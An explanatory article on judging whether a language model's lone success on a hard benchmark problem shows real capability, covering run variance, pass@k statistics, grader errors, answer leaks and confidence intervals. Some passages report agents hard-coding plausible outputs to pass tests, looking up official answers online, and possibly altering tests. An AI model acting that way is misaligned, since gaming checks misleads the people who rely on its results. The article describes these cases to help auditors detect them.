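# When a language model solves one benchmark problem that others fail: how much evidence is needed to call it capability

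## Why the same agent can pass a problem once and fail it the next time

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of problems with an automatic way of marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and agents. An agent is a language model that works through a problem in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The usual result is the percentage of problems solved. Papers and product announcements often also present, as evidence of a new ability, a single hard problem that only one system solved.

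Suppose a paper compares five methods on the 20 hardest problems of a coding benchmark, giving each method one attempt per problem. On one of the 20, the new method succeeds and the other four fail. Such claims are common. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes two such problems from FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 48 extremely hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one that no model had solved before, and GPT-5.4 solved another in one of ten extra runs. Tier 4 is no longer hard for the best models (OpenAI gives a score of 98 percent for GPT-6 Astra), but the example still shows that a celebrated success can be one pass in ten runs.

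### Terms, and four different claims

An *instance* is one problem in a benchmark. A *run* is one independent attempt at an instance, and its *trajectory* is the full record of the model's text, its tool calls and their results. The *scaffold* is the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. A *grader*, which may be a test suite, an answer check or a judge, marks the run as passed or failed. A *method* here means a specific combination of model, scaffold and settings. A *single-instance outlier* is an instance that one method passed and all the others failed.

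The important quantity is the *success rate* p, the probability that a fresh run by a given method passes a given instance. Nobody observes p directly, because each run yields only a pass or a failure, like one toss of a coin of unknown bias.

A single-instance outlier may serve as evidence for four claims that are easily confused. The first is that the method can solve the instance at all, meaning its probability of success, p, is above zero. One genuine pass is enough to show this. The second is that the method solves the instance reliably, meaning p is close to 1. One pass is weak evidence for this, because a method with p = 0.3 would also pass a single run three times in ten. The third is that the method beats its four rivals on this instance, which is a claim about five success rates, and the paper has only one run for each. The fourth is broader, and is the one readers usually take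 away. It is that the method can solve problems of this kind, including instances nobody has run.

Chance alone can easily produce an instance that only one method passes. Suppose all five methods are equally good, each with a pass probability of p = 0.1 on each of the 20 instances, and their runs are independent. The probability that exactly one of the five passes a given instance is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.33, so the expected number of such instances is between six and seven. With p = 0.02, a rate at which most people would call the problem unsolved, the probability is 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴ = 0.09, and the expected number is still nearly two.

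Repeated runs at the edge of a model's ability behave somewhat like this. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but only four were the same, for a total of eight different problems. One run used the web app and the other used Epoch's own scaffold, which may account for some of the difference. One of the four problems it solved twice was one that no other model had solved. Two passes in two runs are better evidence of capability than one pass in ten, but still not much.

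### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the choice favors the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same text.

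A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make it always pick the most likely next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers at this setting to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers varied because rounding makes the sum of several numbers depend on the order in which the machine adds them, and that order depends on how many requests, including other users', the server is handling together. With software that kept the order constant whatever the load, all 1,000 answers were identical. This software was slower, taking 42 seconds in a separate test where the standard software took 26.

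An agent's result also depends on the machine it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for the same Claude model on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource limits. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 percent under the strictest limits to 0.5 percent with no limits, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. Part of that gap comes from limits that consistently handicap the agent. On one statistical task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container crashes before they start writing the solution. Chance also contributes, since a momentary spike in memory use can crash one run but not the next. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's procedure to reset the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts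 than version 3.0. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also lists ambiguous task instructions, changes of plan, and randomness in the model and its environment as sources of variation between runs.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an agent's benchmark score varies between runs. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that an agent has to resolve, with unit tests to check each fix. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the full benchmark, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in the scaffold R2E-Gym, for example, solved between 21.4 and 26.4 percent of the issues. Setting the temperature to 0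 did not reduce the standard deviation between runs for any of the six model-scaffold pairs, and increased it for four.

These swings are in an average over 500 instances, where most of the luck cancels out, as it can't on a single instance. Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs are needed to detect a given improvement in such an average.

They also found that two runs of the same agent on the same instance usually first differ within the first 1 percent of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding, the median first difference in the simpler scaffold, nano-agent, came at token 5 at the model's normal temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. After the split, each run builds on its own earlier text, so a small difference in wording shifts the probabilities of the next tokens, which can lead to a different tool call and a different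 result from the tool.

One pair of runs shows how a small early difference can lead to a different result. The problem, from the web framework Django, is to add a method that lets a program loop over the pages of a Paginator object. Qwen3-32B tried it twice at temperature 0, and the two trajectories matched for 93 tokens. At token 94, Run 1 continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and Run 2 with "Let me check the Django source code". Run 1 then searched inside one file, whose path it had assumed, while Run 2 searched the whole directory. Run 1 had the right file but failed because it put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the Python syntax. Run 2 explored more of the code, found the right place and passed.

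The two runs show that this agent's p on this instance was neither 0 nor 1, at a setting that many people still take to be deterministic. They are not enough to tell whether the phrase at token 94 caused the failure, because any of the many tokens after it might also have come out differently.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two statistics describe an instance whose outcome varies. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs passes, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k pass. If p were known, they would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pᵏ. For k = 1 both reduce to p, which is the familiar *pass@1*. With n runs of which c passed, the standard estimates are

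pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and equals zero when b is larger than a. The formulas simply count. Of all the ways to pick k of the n runs, some contain only failures and some contain only passes. Take an instance with 3 passes in 10 runs:

| k | Groups of k runs | Only failures | pass@k | Only passes | pass^k |
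|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 45 | 21 | 1 − 21/45 = 0.53 | 3 | 3/45 = 0.07 |
| 3 | 120 | 35 | 1 − 35/120 = 0.71 | 1 | 1/120 = 0.01 |
| 5 | 252 | 21 | 1 − 21/252 = 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

An admirer of the method can therefore report 92 percent and a critic 0 percent from the same ten runs. The critic's figure is zero because the ten runs include only three passes, too few to make a group of five. If p really is 0.3, the probability of five passes in a row is 0.3⁵ = 0.002, and the true pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, not 0.92. The estimates are right on average over many repetitions of the experiment, but any single estimate from ten runs can be well off.

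Scores for a whole benchmark are averages over its instances. In the data of Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4 percent, a pass@5 (at least one success in five runs) of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 (success in all five) of 15.5 percent. The difference between the last two figures means that five runs on a randomly chosen instance would give a mixture of passes and failures 37.4 percent of the time. The figures also show that the agent's chance of success varies between instances. If it were 34.4 percent on every instance, pass@5 would be 88 percent and pass^5 about half a percent. So there must be some instances that the agent solves nearly always, many that it solves almost never, and a wide band in between where the result of a single run depends partly on chance.

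How often repeated runs disagree depends on the agent and the tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, half of the scenarios were unstable over five runs, but the study used a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, chosen because its results were inconsistent enough to reveal variance. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five repeats but only 12 of them every time. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests models on particle-physics software, 231 of 280 model-task pairs gave the same result all five times.

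| Source | Repeated five times | Always passed | Never passed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 500 instances (estimate from ten runs) | 15.5% | 47.1% | 37.4% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 500 instances (estimate from ten runs) | 49.1% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| *AgentLens* | 32 scenarios | 47% | 3% | 50% |
| *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* | 87 tasks | 14% | 72% | 14% |
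| *HEPToolBench 1.2* | 280 model-task pairs | 82.5% together with "never" | see left | 17.5% |

An agent's results can vary between runs even when the scoring has no pass/fail threshold, so the instability is not only a matter of nearly identical runs landing on either side of one. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), agents had to improve a program that predicts late flights, and the score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Six agent-model pairings made 52 runs each under the same settings. Among runs that kept to the task's data rules, the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, while the average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. Scores therefore varied at least as much between runs of the same pairing as between pairings.

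Better models still give inconsistent results, but on harder problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models without tools on 544 questions that most people find easy, asking each question six times. GPT-6.2 Astra was almost perfectly repeatable, with a pass@4 (at least one success in four attempts) of 97.9 percent and a pass^4 (success in all four) of 97.5 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18, scored 83.6 and 52.6 percent. On agent tasks, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) found that reliability had improved far less than accuracy over two years of model releases. A hard subset of a benchmark collects the problems that current methods can only just solve or just fail to solve, so it collects those with unstable results.

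### Mixed outcomes on Toolathlon

The best evidence on what separates a passing run from a failing one comes from Toolathlon, a benchmark introduced in *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), with 108 office, research and technical tasks across 32 applications. In a typical task, the agent must update a page of job candidates from a pile of résumés without being told which format to use. Each model attempts each task three times. Claude-4.5-Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, succeeded in 38.6 percent of its attempts (pass@1). It solved 51.9 percent of the tasks at least once (pass@3) and 20.4 percent all three times (pass^3).

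*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed the public trajectories of 22 models, which contain 2,286 model-task pairs with exactly three runs. The model passed every time in 286 pairs and never passed in 1,485. The other 515 pairs, 22.5 percent of the total, had mixed outcomes, with one pass in 267 and two in 248. Of the 801 pairs with at least one pass, almost two-thirds also had a failure.

From these counts, if we choose a passing run at random, there is a 68 percent chance that a randomly chosen one of the other two runs by the same model on the same task also passed. There are 858 passing runs in the model-task pairs that always passed, 496 in the pairs with two passes and 267 in the pairs with one. The chance that the other run passed is 1, one half and 0 respectively, which gives (858 + 248) / 1,621. This is an average over easy and hard tasks, and the figure is presumably lower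 for a task that four other methods have just failed.

A model can fail three runs in a row even when p is above zero. With p = 0.1, this happens with probability 0.9³ = 0.73, so the pairs that never passed very likely include some that would have passed with more runs. A single failure by a rival method in a comparison is even weaker evidence that the method can't solve the problem.

To compare passing with failing runs, Lee defined a usual set of tools for each task, made up of the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. He scored each run's overlap with that set by dividing the number of tools in both by the number in either. Within the same model and task, passing runs scored 0.060 higher on average (95 percent interval 0.043 to 0.077, from the 488 pairs with enough data). The gap was close to zero through the first half of the run and became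 detectable only at the three-quarter mark. After a call to a tool outside the usual set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too.

This is compatible with the finding that runs diverge almost at once, because the two studies measure different things. Bjarnason and colleagues recorded when the text of two runs first differs, while Lee recorded when passing and failing runs begin to differ systematically in their choice of tools. Two runs can first differ at the fifth token and both remain on course to pass for a long time. In Lee's data, even the first tool call did not predict the outcome. Runs that opened with the less common choice passed 51.3 percent of the time. The Django pair, in which an early difference seems to have led directly to the result, may not be typical.

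Lee interprets the result to mean that drifting away from the usual tools causes a capable agent to fail. The data support a weaker reading equally well. An agent may start using unusual tools because its plan has already collapsed, in which case the late gap would be a symptom of the failure. Lee concedes that some unobserved feature of a run could produce both the drift and the failure, and proposes an experiment that would intervene mid-run. The effect is also modest, since the passing side showed the greater overlap in only 59.8 percent of the pairs. "Capable" here means only that the model passed once or twice in three runs, assuming the grader was right.

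### Run noise and question noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of variation in benchmark scores. *Run noise*, which he calls prediction noise, arises because the same method gives different results on the same instance. *Question noise*, which he calls data noise, arises because the benchmark contains only some of the instances that would have been equally suitable. If p is the method's probability of passing an instance, the total variance of pass/fail results is the average of p(1 − p) over the instances, which is the run noise, plus the variance of p across instances, which is the question noise. More runs reduce the run noise in an average score but not the question noise. Wang gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions on which model A is right 50 times and model B 52 times, and neither ever changes an answer. There is no run noise,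 but either count would typically shift by about five on another 100 questions of the same sort, so B's lead means little. Only run noise matters for a claim about one particular instance, and more runs can reduce it. But even 100 passes in 100 runs on that instance show only that the method can solve one problem of its kind.

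## Checking that the success is genuine

When only one method solves a problem, the first step is to read its passing run and check the work it produced. Rerunning the agent can't replace this step. If the agent makes the same mistake every time and the grader always misses it, ten fresh runs will give ten passes without the agent ever solving the problem. The auditor needs the final output, the trajectory and the grader, as well as the other methods' failed runs, because some errors show up only in those runs.

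### Wrong work that passes

In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call a patch (a proposed change to a program) plausible if it passes a given set of tests. It is correct only if it does what the task requires, which covers much more than passing those tests.

One SWE-bench issue asks for a change in how Django gives a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only a password that was already text. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 patches that passed even though they left out the conversion to text.

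That example comes from an audit of all of SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues had a language model write tests for code that the original tests never reached. The model then wrote wrong but plausible patches, and more tests to catch them. The team ran the stronger tests on 11,041 patches from the top 30 leaderboard agents, all of which had passed the original tests. Of these, 2,184 (19.8 percent) failed. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

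Stronger tests can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues inspected theirs by hand and found that, for 53 of the 500 instances, the new tests required incidental details of the reference solution. They repaired those tests before calculating the 19.8 percent. Excluding those 53 instances leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2 percent. Two earlier studies summarized in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) gave lower figures of 7.8 percent of the passing patches from three systems and 12.75 percent of 251 patches from one system.

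These figures give the share of passes that are wrong. The grader's error rate, the share of wrong patches that it passes, is higher. Thirty agents each attempted 500 instances, and 3,959 of the 15,000 attempts failed the original tests. If all of those were wrong, the original tests passed 2,184 of 6,143 wrong attempts, or 36 percent.

A harder benchmark does not necessarily have better tests. The best agent scored only 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro. Yet on a sample of 150 problems that at least one agent had passed, the stronger tests cut the average score by 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports 484 false passes in SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training agents. For 81 of the affected tasks, the researchers could not add a reliable new test, most often because every passing patch except the reference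 solution was incorrect. A paper that named an agent as the only one to solve such a task would be wrong.

Some false passes are visible in the trajectory, most clearly when code returns a fixed value where it should compute one. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 1,634 trajectories from three benchmarks, and checked a sample of the flagged ones by hand. On two of the benchmarks, which involve writing scientific code and reproducing published research, they found several cases of agents hard-coding "plausible" solutions to pass the tests. An auditor should also look for changes to the tests or to the software that runs them. Wu and colleagues describe an older experiment on repairing the PHP interpreter that used the repaired interpreter to help decide whether its own tests passed.

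Other false passes, such as the 25 Django patches, look normal in the logs, so the auditor has to compare the patch with the requirement and try inputs that the tests left out. A patch that differs from the reference solution deserves a closer look, but it may still be correct. In one study that Wu and colleagues cite, 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in form from the developers' own.

### Why grading errors matter most on the hardest problems

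The success rate p counts every pass, deserved or not. Let q be the probability that a run does correct work, and f the probability that the grader passes a run whose work is wrong. If the grader passes all correct work, then

p = q + (1 − q) f

share of passes that are false = (1 − q) f / p

Suppose that the grader passes 1 percent of wrong runs (f) and that 0.2 percent of runs do correct work (q). Out of 100,000 runs, 200 do correct work and pass. The other 99,800 are wrong, and the grader passes 998 of them. That makes 1,198 passes, of which 998, or 83 percent, are false. On an instance that the method solves half the time, only about 1 percent of the same grader's passes would be false.

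| True success rate q | False share if f = 0.1% | False share if f = 1% | False share if f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.2% | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.02% | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |

A grader can be accurate enough to measure a benchmark's average score but useless on its hardest problems. Nobody knows in advance how likely a genuine solution to such a problem is, but the failure of every other method suggests that the probability is low.

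Experiments show the same pattern. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies an equivalent formula to mathematical problems and reports a check of it in which human experts re-marked answers that an automatic checker had passed. The share of false passes was higher for problems that had needed five to eight attempts than for those that had needed two. Language models given the same task underestimated the errors. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), the share of false passes on short programming problems also grew with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and slowly for Code Llama. This is probably because the models solve easy problems early, so the late passes come from problems they can hardly solve.

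The comparison of five methods on 20 hard instances involves 100 runs. If no method can solve any instance and f is 1 percent, the probability of at least one pass is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63. That pass would very likely be the only one on its instance, so it would look the same as a real breakthrough.

This calculation treats grading errors as independent, which they often aren't. Agents tend to make the same natural mistake, as with the Django password, and a test that misses it will pass several methods. The instance then looks easy and produces no outlier. The error rate also varies greatly between instances, so the auditor needs f for the instance in question, not a benchmark average.

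One way to test a grader is to give it work known to be wrong. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), the researchers wrote plausible wrong patches from the issue text alone, such as a fix that covers the reported case but not the general one. They judged 30.0 percent of the test suites too weak. This is a lower bound, since failing to find a wrong patch that passes doesn't prove none exists. They also wrote correct patches that differed from the reference, and judged 17.6 percent of the suites too strict.

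### Faulty problems and answer keys

An overly strict grader can make one method look like an outlier by wrongly failing the others. Suppose five methods fix a bug, but the test requires a particular error message that the issue never mentions. Only the method that happens to use that wording will pass. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a corrected edition of SWE-bench Pro revised 102 of 731 tasks, 75 of them because the tests enforced details that the task did not specify.

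Mistakes in a mathematical benchmark can also change which models are credited with solving a problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two corrections from January 2026. One problem had a faulty grader. After regrading the stored answers, Epoch AI credited five model settings with a correct solution: GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort, and GPT-5 Pro. The other problem had an error in its statement. Epoch AI corrected it and reran every model that had scored over 10 percent on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved it.

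Those two corrections were a small part of the problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, the update corrected 12 and removed 7, or 38 percent in total. The share was probably higher among the problems that no model had solved, because a wrong answer key causes correct answers to be marked wrong.

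Evidence that the answer key is wrong usually appears in the failed runs. If several methods reach the same "wrong" answer by different routes, the key is more suspect than the methods. The one run that matched the key also needs explaining, because it may have made the same mistake as the problem's author or found the official answer somewhere.

### Leaked answers and shortcuts

Kapoor and colleagues found that in eight of 1,634 trajectories, an agent had obtained the official answer online, either from the benchmark's published files or from a paper. That is about 0.5 percent, which would barely change an average score. But if a model can really solve a particular problem in only 0.2 percent of attempts, answers looked up in 0.5 percent of attempts would outnumber real solutions by more than two to one.

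A scaffold can also leak answers before the agent starts work. TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, came with an agent whose instructions included worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after paying for the runs that some of these examples were benchmark problems, so they discarded all of that agent's results.

Both kinds of leak are easy to see in a trajectory. An agent that looks up the answer will usually search for the benchmark by name or open a page that contains the solution, and then submit it. Leaked examples appear in the instructions at the top of the log. An answer memorized in training is much harder to spot, because at most the auditor sees a correct answer with too little work before it.

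Problems that the developer has never seen offer a partial check on memorization. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had 28 of the 48 problems in the old Tier 4, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the rest. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of those it didn't have. A leak would have raised the score on the problems OpenAI had, though the difference was not statistically significant. Anyone assessing a claim about one problem needs to find out whether the developer had it.

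GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, but in Epoch AI's preliminary analysis, it appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known the preprint existed.

A model that solves a problem by finding an obscure earlier result has still solved it. Mathematicians look for such results too, and finding one that fits is a useful skill. But the solution is evidence that the model can find and apply a relevant result, and only weak evidence that it can carry out the long derivation the author had in mind. A reader who expects similar success on the next problem is assuming that an earlier result will provide a shortcut there too. In a trajectory with this kind of shortcut, the model brings in an outside result and then skips most of the expected steps. The problem's author is the best person to notice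 this, because only the author knows which steps were supposed to be hard.

### Correct results from haphazard runs

A run may also reach a correct result through haphazard trial and error. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues built *AgentLens* to detect such runs automatically. Their data are separate from the 32 repeated scenarios described earlier. They collected 2,614 trajectories from eight models on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all in the OpenHands scaffold, and scored them as follows.

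1. A program splits each trajectory into steps, or *states*, and labels each as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label depends on what came before. Reading a file counts as exploration at first, but as verification if the agent has already edited that file.
2. The program merges several passing runs of the same task into one reference. Runs that begin alike share a path, which branches where they take different approaches. Equivalent actions, such as searching for the same text with two different tools, count as one. A run is never part of the reference used to score it.
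3. Each run gets a score from 0 to 100. Half of it depends on how much of the nearest path in the reference the run covered, and on how steadily it moved forward without backtracking or blind retries. Another 40 percent measures whether it went through similar steps and stages in a similar order. The last ten points go to every run that passes.
4. Passing runs that score 70 or more are Ideal, those from 47 up to 70 are Solid, and those below 47 are *Lucky Passes*.

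Only 47 tasks had the five passing runs that the researchers required for a reference. Of the 1,136 passing runs on those tasks, 229 were Ideal, 785 Solid and 122 Lucky, which makes 10.7 percent Lucky. The rate differed widely between models:

| Model | Runs that passed | Share of passes that were Lucky |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 18.7% |
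| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 4.1% |

The table gives little support for reading a Lucky Pass as a fluke that the agent couldn't repeat. GPT-4o passed least often and had few Lucky Passes, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed more than twice as often and had many. Opus 4.6 frequently made a short, direct edit and stopped without testing it, which is careless but may well work again.

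The 10.7 percent figure also depends on design choices. The researchers took the cutoff from a pilot set of 278 runs, in which a score of 46.4 best separated passes from failures. They rounded it up to 47 and applied it to a somewhat different score. By their own classification, 15 of the 122 Lucky Passes were valid solutions that took an unusual approach, and excluding them lowers the rate to 9.4 percent. With new references built from five runs by other models, the rate was 8.3 percent.

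A patch with a low score can still be correct, and someone who needs the bug fixed can use it however the agent arrived at it. But *AgentLens* calls these patches correct only because they passed the tests, and some of them probably aren't. It labels 41 of the 122 cases "incomplete implementation", meaning a partial fix that the tests were too weak to catch. On one task, from the Python library Requests, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug, never edited the library's source code, and passed. A run that changes no source code can't have fixed the bug, so either the tests were faulty or the log is incomplete. Those cases belong with the grading errors, and an auditor should worry about them most.

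The method has a more basic limitation for a single-instance outlier, because it builds its reference from other passing runs of the same task, and there are none when only one run has ever passed. The auditor can still use the method's labels to check whether the agent tested its fix, and whether the final edit followed from something it had learned or was just the latest in a series of guesses. The answers may help explain the success, but they can't replace the missing reference or show how often the agent would succeed again.

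### What one genuine success proves

A success that passes the audit shows that the method can solve the instance at all (q, and therefore p, is above zero), given the same tools, time and help from people. GPT-5.4's single success in eleven runs on another Tier 4 problem, if genuine, shows the same for that problem.

For an open research problem this is enough, because people want the solution itself and don't need the model to find it again. A proof found once in a thousand attempts is as valid as one found every time. The base-rate problem also becomes manageable. Experts have only one output to check, so they can check it thoroughly, which brings f close to zero. The share of passes that are false is then small even when q is tiny.

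One example is the first solution on FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* traces the problem to a conjecture in a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had attempted it several times since. A hypergraph is a set of points together with a list of groups of those points. In this problem, every point must belong to at least one group, and for any selection of groups, at most n points may lie in exactly one of the selected groups. The question is how many points such a hypergraph can have. The task was to find a general method that beats the known construction by a constant factor and already does so at n = 15, where the known construction gives 43 points.

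Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. According to Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, Brian confirmed it and planned to write it up for publication. He had earlier wondered whether the same approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* formalizes the improved construction in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. With this much separate confirmation, a hidden weakness in one automatic grader can't explain the result.

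Automatic checks of solutions to open problems also need auditing. Epoch AI removed two other open problems in July 2026 because their checking programs would not identify correct solutions reliably enough, according to its *FrontierMath* changelog. Checking a proof in Lean removes most of the doubt about it, but the Lean statement has to match the original problem. In a later benchmark of 68 open problems, Epoch AI had AI translate 18 of the statements into Lean and warned that errors might remain.

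Epoch AI also removed the hypergraph problem, judging that it had never been notable enough for the benchmark. That decision doesn't make the solution any less valid. Who deserves credit for a solution is a separate question. Epoch AI now uses the label "human + AI" when people actively steered the model but the AI was still instrumental, because such a success doesn't show what the model can do alone.

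Other models later repeated the hypergraph result. Epoch AI gave each of six models four attempts in its own scaffold. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each succeeded twice and Claude Opus 4.6 once, although Epoch AI did not check whether they could write a full proof. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking failed all four times. Epoch AI ran these three to find out which model was the first able to solve the problem, but four failures are too few to tell, because a model with Opus 4.6's success rate of one in four would fail all four attempts with probability 0.75⁴ = 0.32.

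## Rerunning the problem to estimate the success rate

One genuine pass shows that the success rate p is above zero, but gives very little idea how far above. For one pass in one run, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for p is 2.5 to 100 percent. Someone who initially considered every value of p equally likely would now be 95 percent sure that it lies between 16 and 99 percent. Narrowing the range requires more runs.

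### Why the discovery run does not count

The *discovery run* is the run whose success drew attention to the instance. It can't also serve as a test, because nobody would be examining the instance if the run had failed.

Suppose an agent has a success rate of p = 2 percent on each of 100 hard problems and tries each one once. On average, it solves two. For each solved problem, the exact 95 percent confidence interval is 2.5 to 100 percent, which excludes the true rate. The intervals for the failures, 98 on average, include the true rate, so coverage over all 100 problems is still at least 95 percent. But people are likely to write about only the solved problems, and the interval misses the true rate for all of those.

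The estimate should come from *fresh reruns*, which are made after the problem was singled out and whose number is fixed in advance. If an agent passes four of ten fresh reruns, the estimate is 4/10, not 5/11, which would count the original success.

The reruns also have to use the same method as the original run. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 25 percent with the usual limit of 100,000 tokens and 29 percent with ten times as many. Some of that gap may be random variation between runs, but a rerun with a larger token budget still estimates the success rate of a different method. The article also discloses that, because of a software bug, GPT-5 ran at medium reasoning effort instead of the planned high effort. Anyone repeating a success should check the logs for the settings actually used.

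### Intervals for a handful of runs

If s of n fresh reruns pass, the natural estimate of the success rate p is p̂ = s/n. The textbook 95 percent interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, which makes averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, so it can be unreliable with only ten results. If every run passes or every run fails, the interval has zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated evaluations with known success rates and found that even with 100 results, the interval contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time.

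Three other intervals work better.

The *Clopper-Pearson* interval, the "exact" one used above, excludes values of p that would make the result too surprising. Its lower end is the p at which s or more passes would occur 2.5 percent of the time, and its upper end is the p at which s or fewer would occur that often. It contains the true rate at least 95 percent of the time and usually more, so it tends to be wider than necessary.

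The *Wilson* interval still uses a bell curve, but for each candidate value of p it works out the spread that this value would produce. With z = 1.96, its ends are

(s + z²/2 ± z√(s(n − s)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

The *Beta-posterior* interval is Bayesian, so it starts from a *prior*, a distribution describing beliefs about p before the runs. If the prior is uniform, the distribution after the runs is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), and the interval excludes 2.5 percent of the probability at each end. It is the only one of the three that gives a probability that p lies in a particular range, but that probability depends on the prior. A uniform prior is generous for a problem that every other method failed, because it implies an average success rate of 50 percent before the first run.

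| Passes | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% to 100% | 21% to 100% | 2.5% to 100% | 16% to 99% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% | 0.2% to 28% |
| 1 of 11 | −8% to 26% | 2% to 38% | 0.2% to 41% | 2% to 38% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 61% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% | 72% to 99.8% |

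Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Beta interval and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide, but the wider interval may be better when successes are rare and runs are few. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the Wilson interval performed worst with 11 observations and a true rate of 95 percent, where it contained the true rate only 89 percent of the time. Because the interval treats passes and failures symmetrically, the same is true at a rate of 5 percent, which is plausible for a problem that a model has passed once in 11 runs.

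### How many passes in a row show reliability

A paper may claim that its method solves the problem reliably. To support this, the authors need to rule out every success rate up to some value p₀. If p is p₀ or less, the probability of n passes in n runs is at most p₀ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent or less gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p₀)

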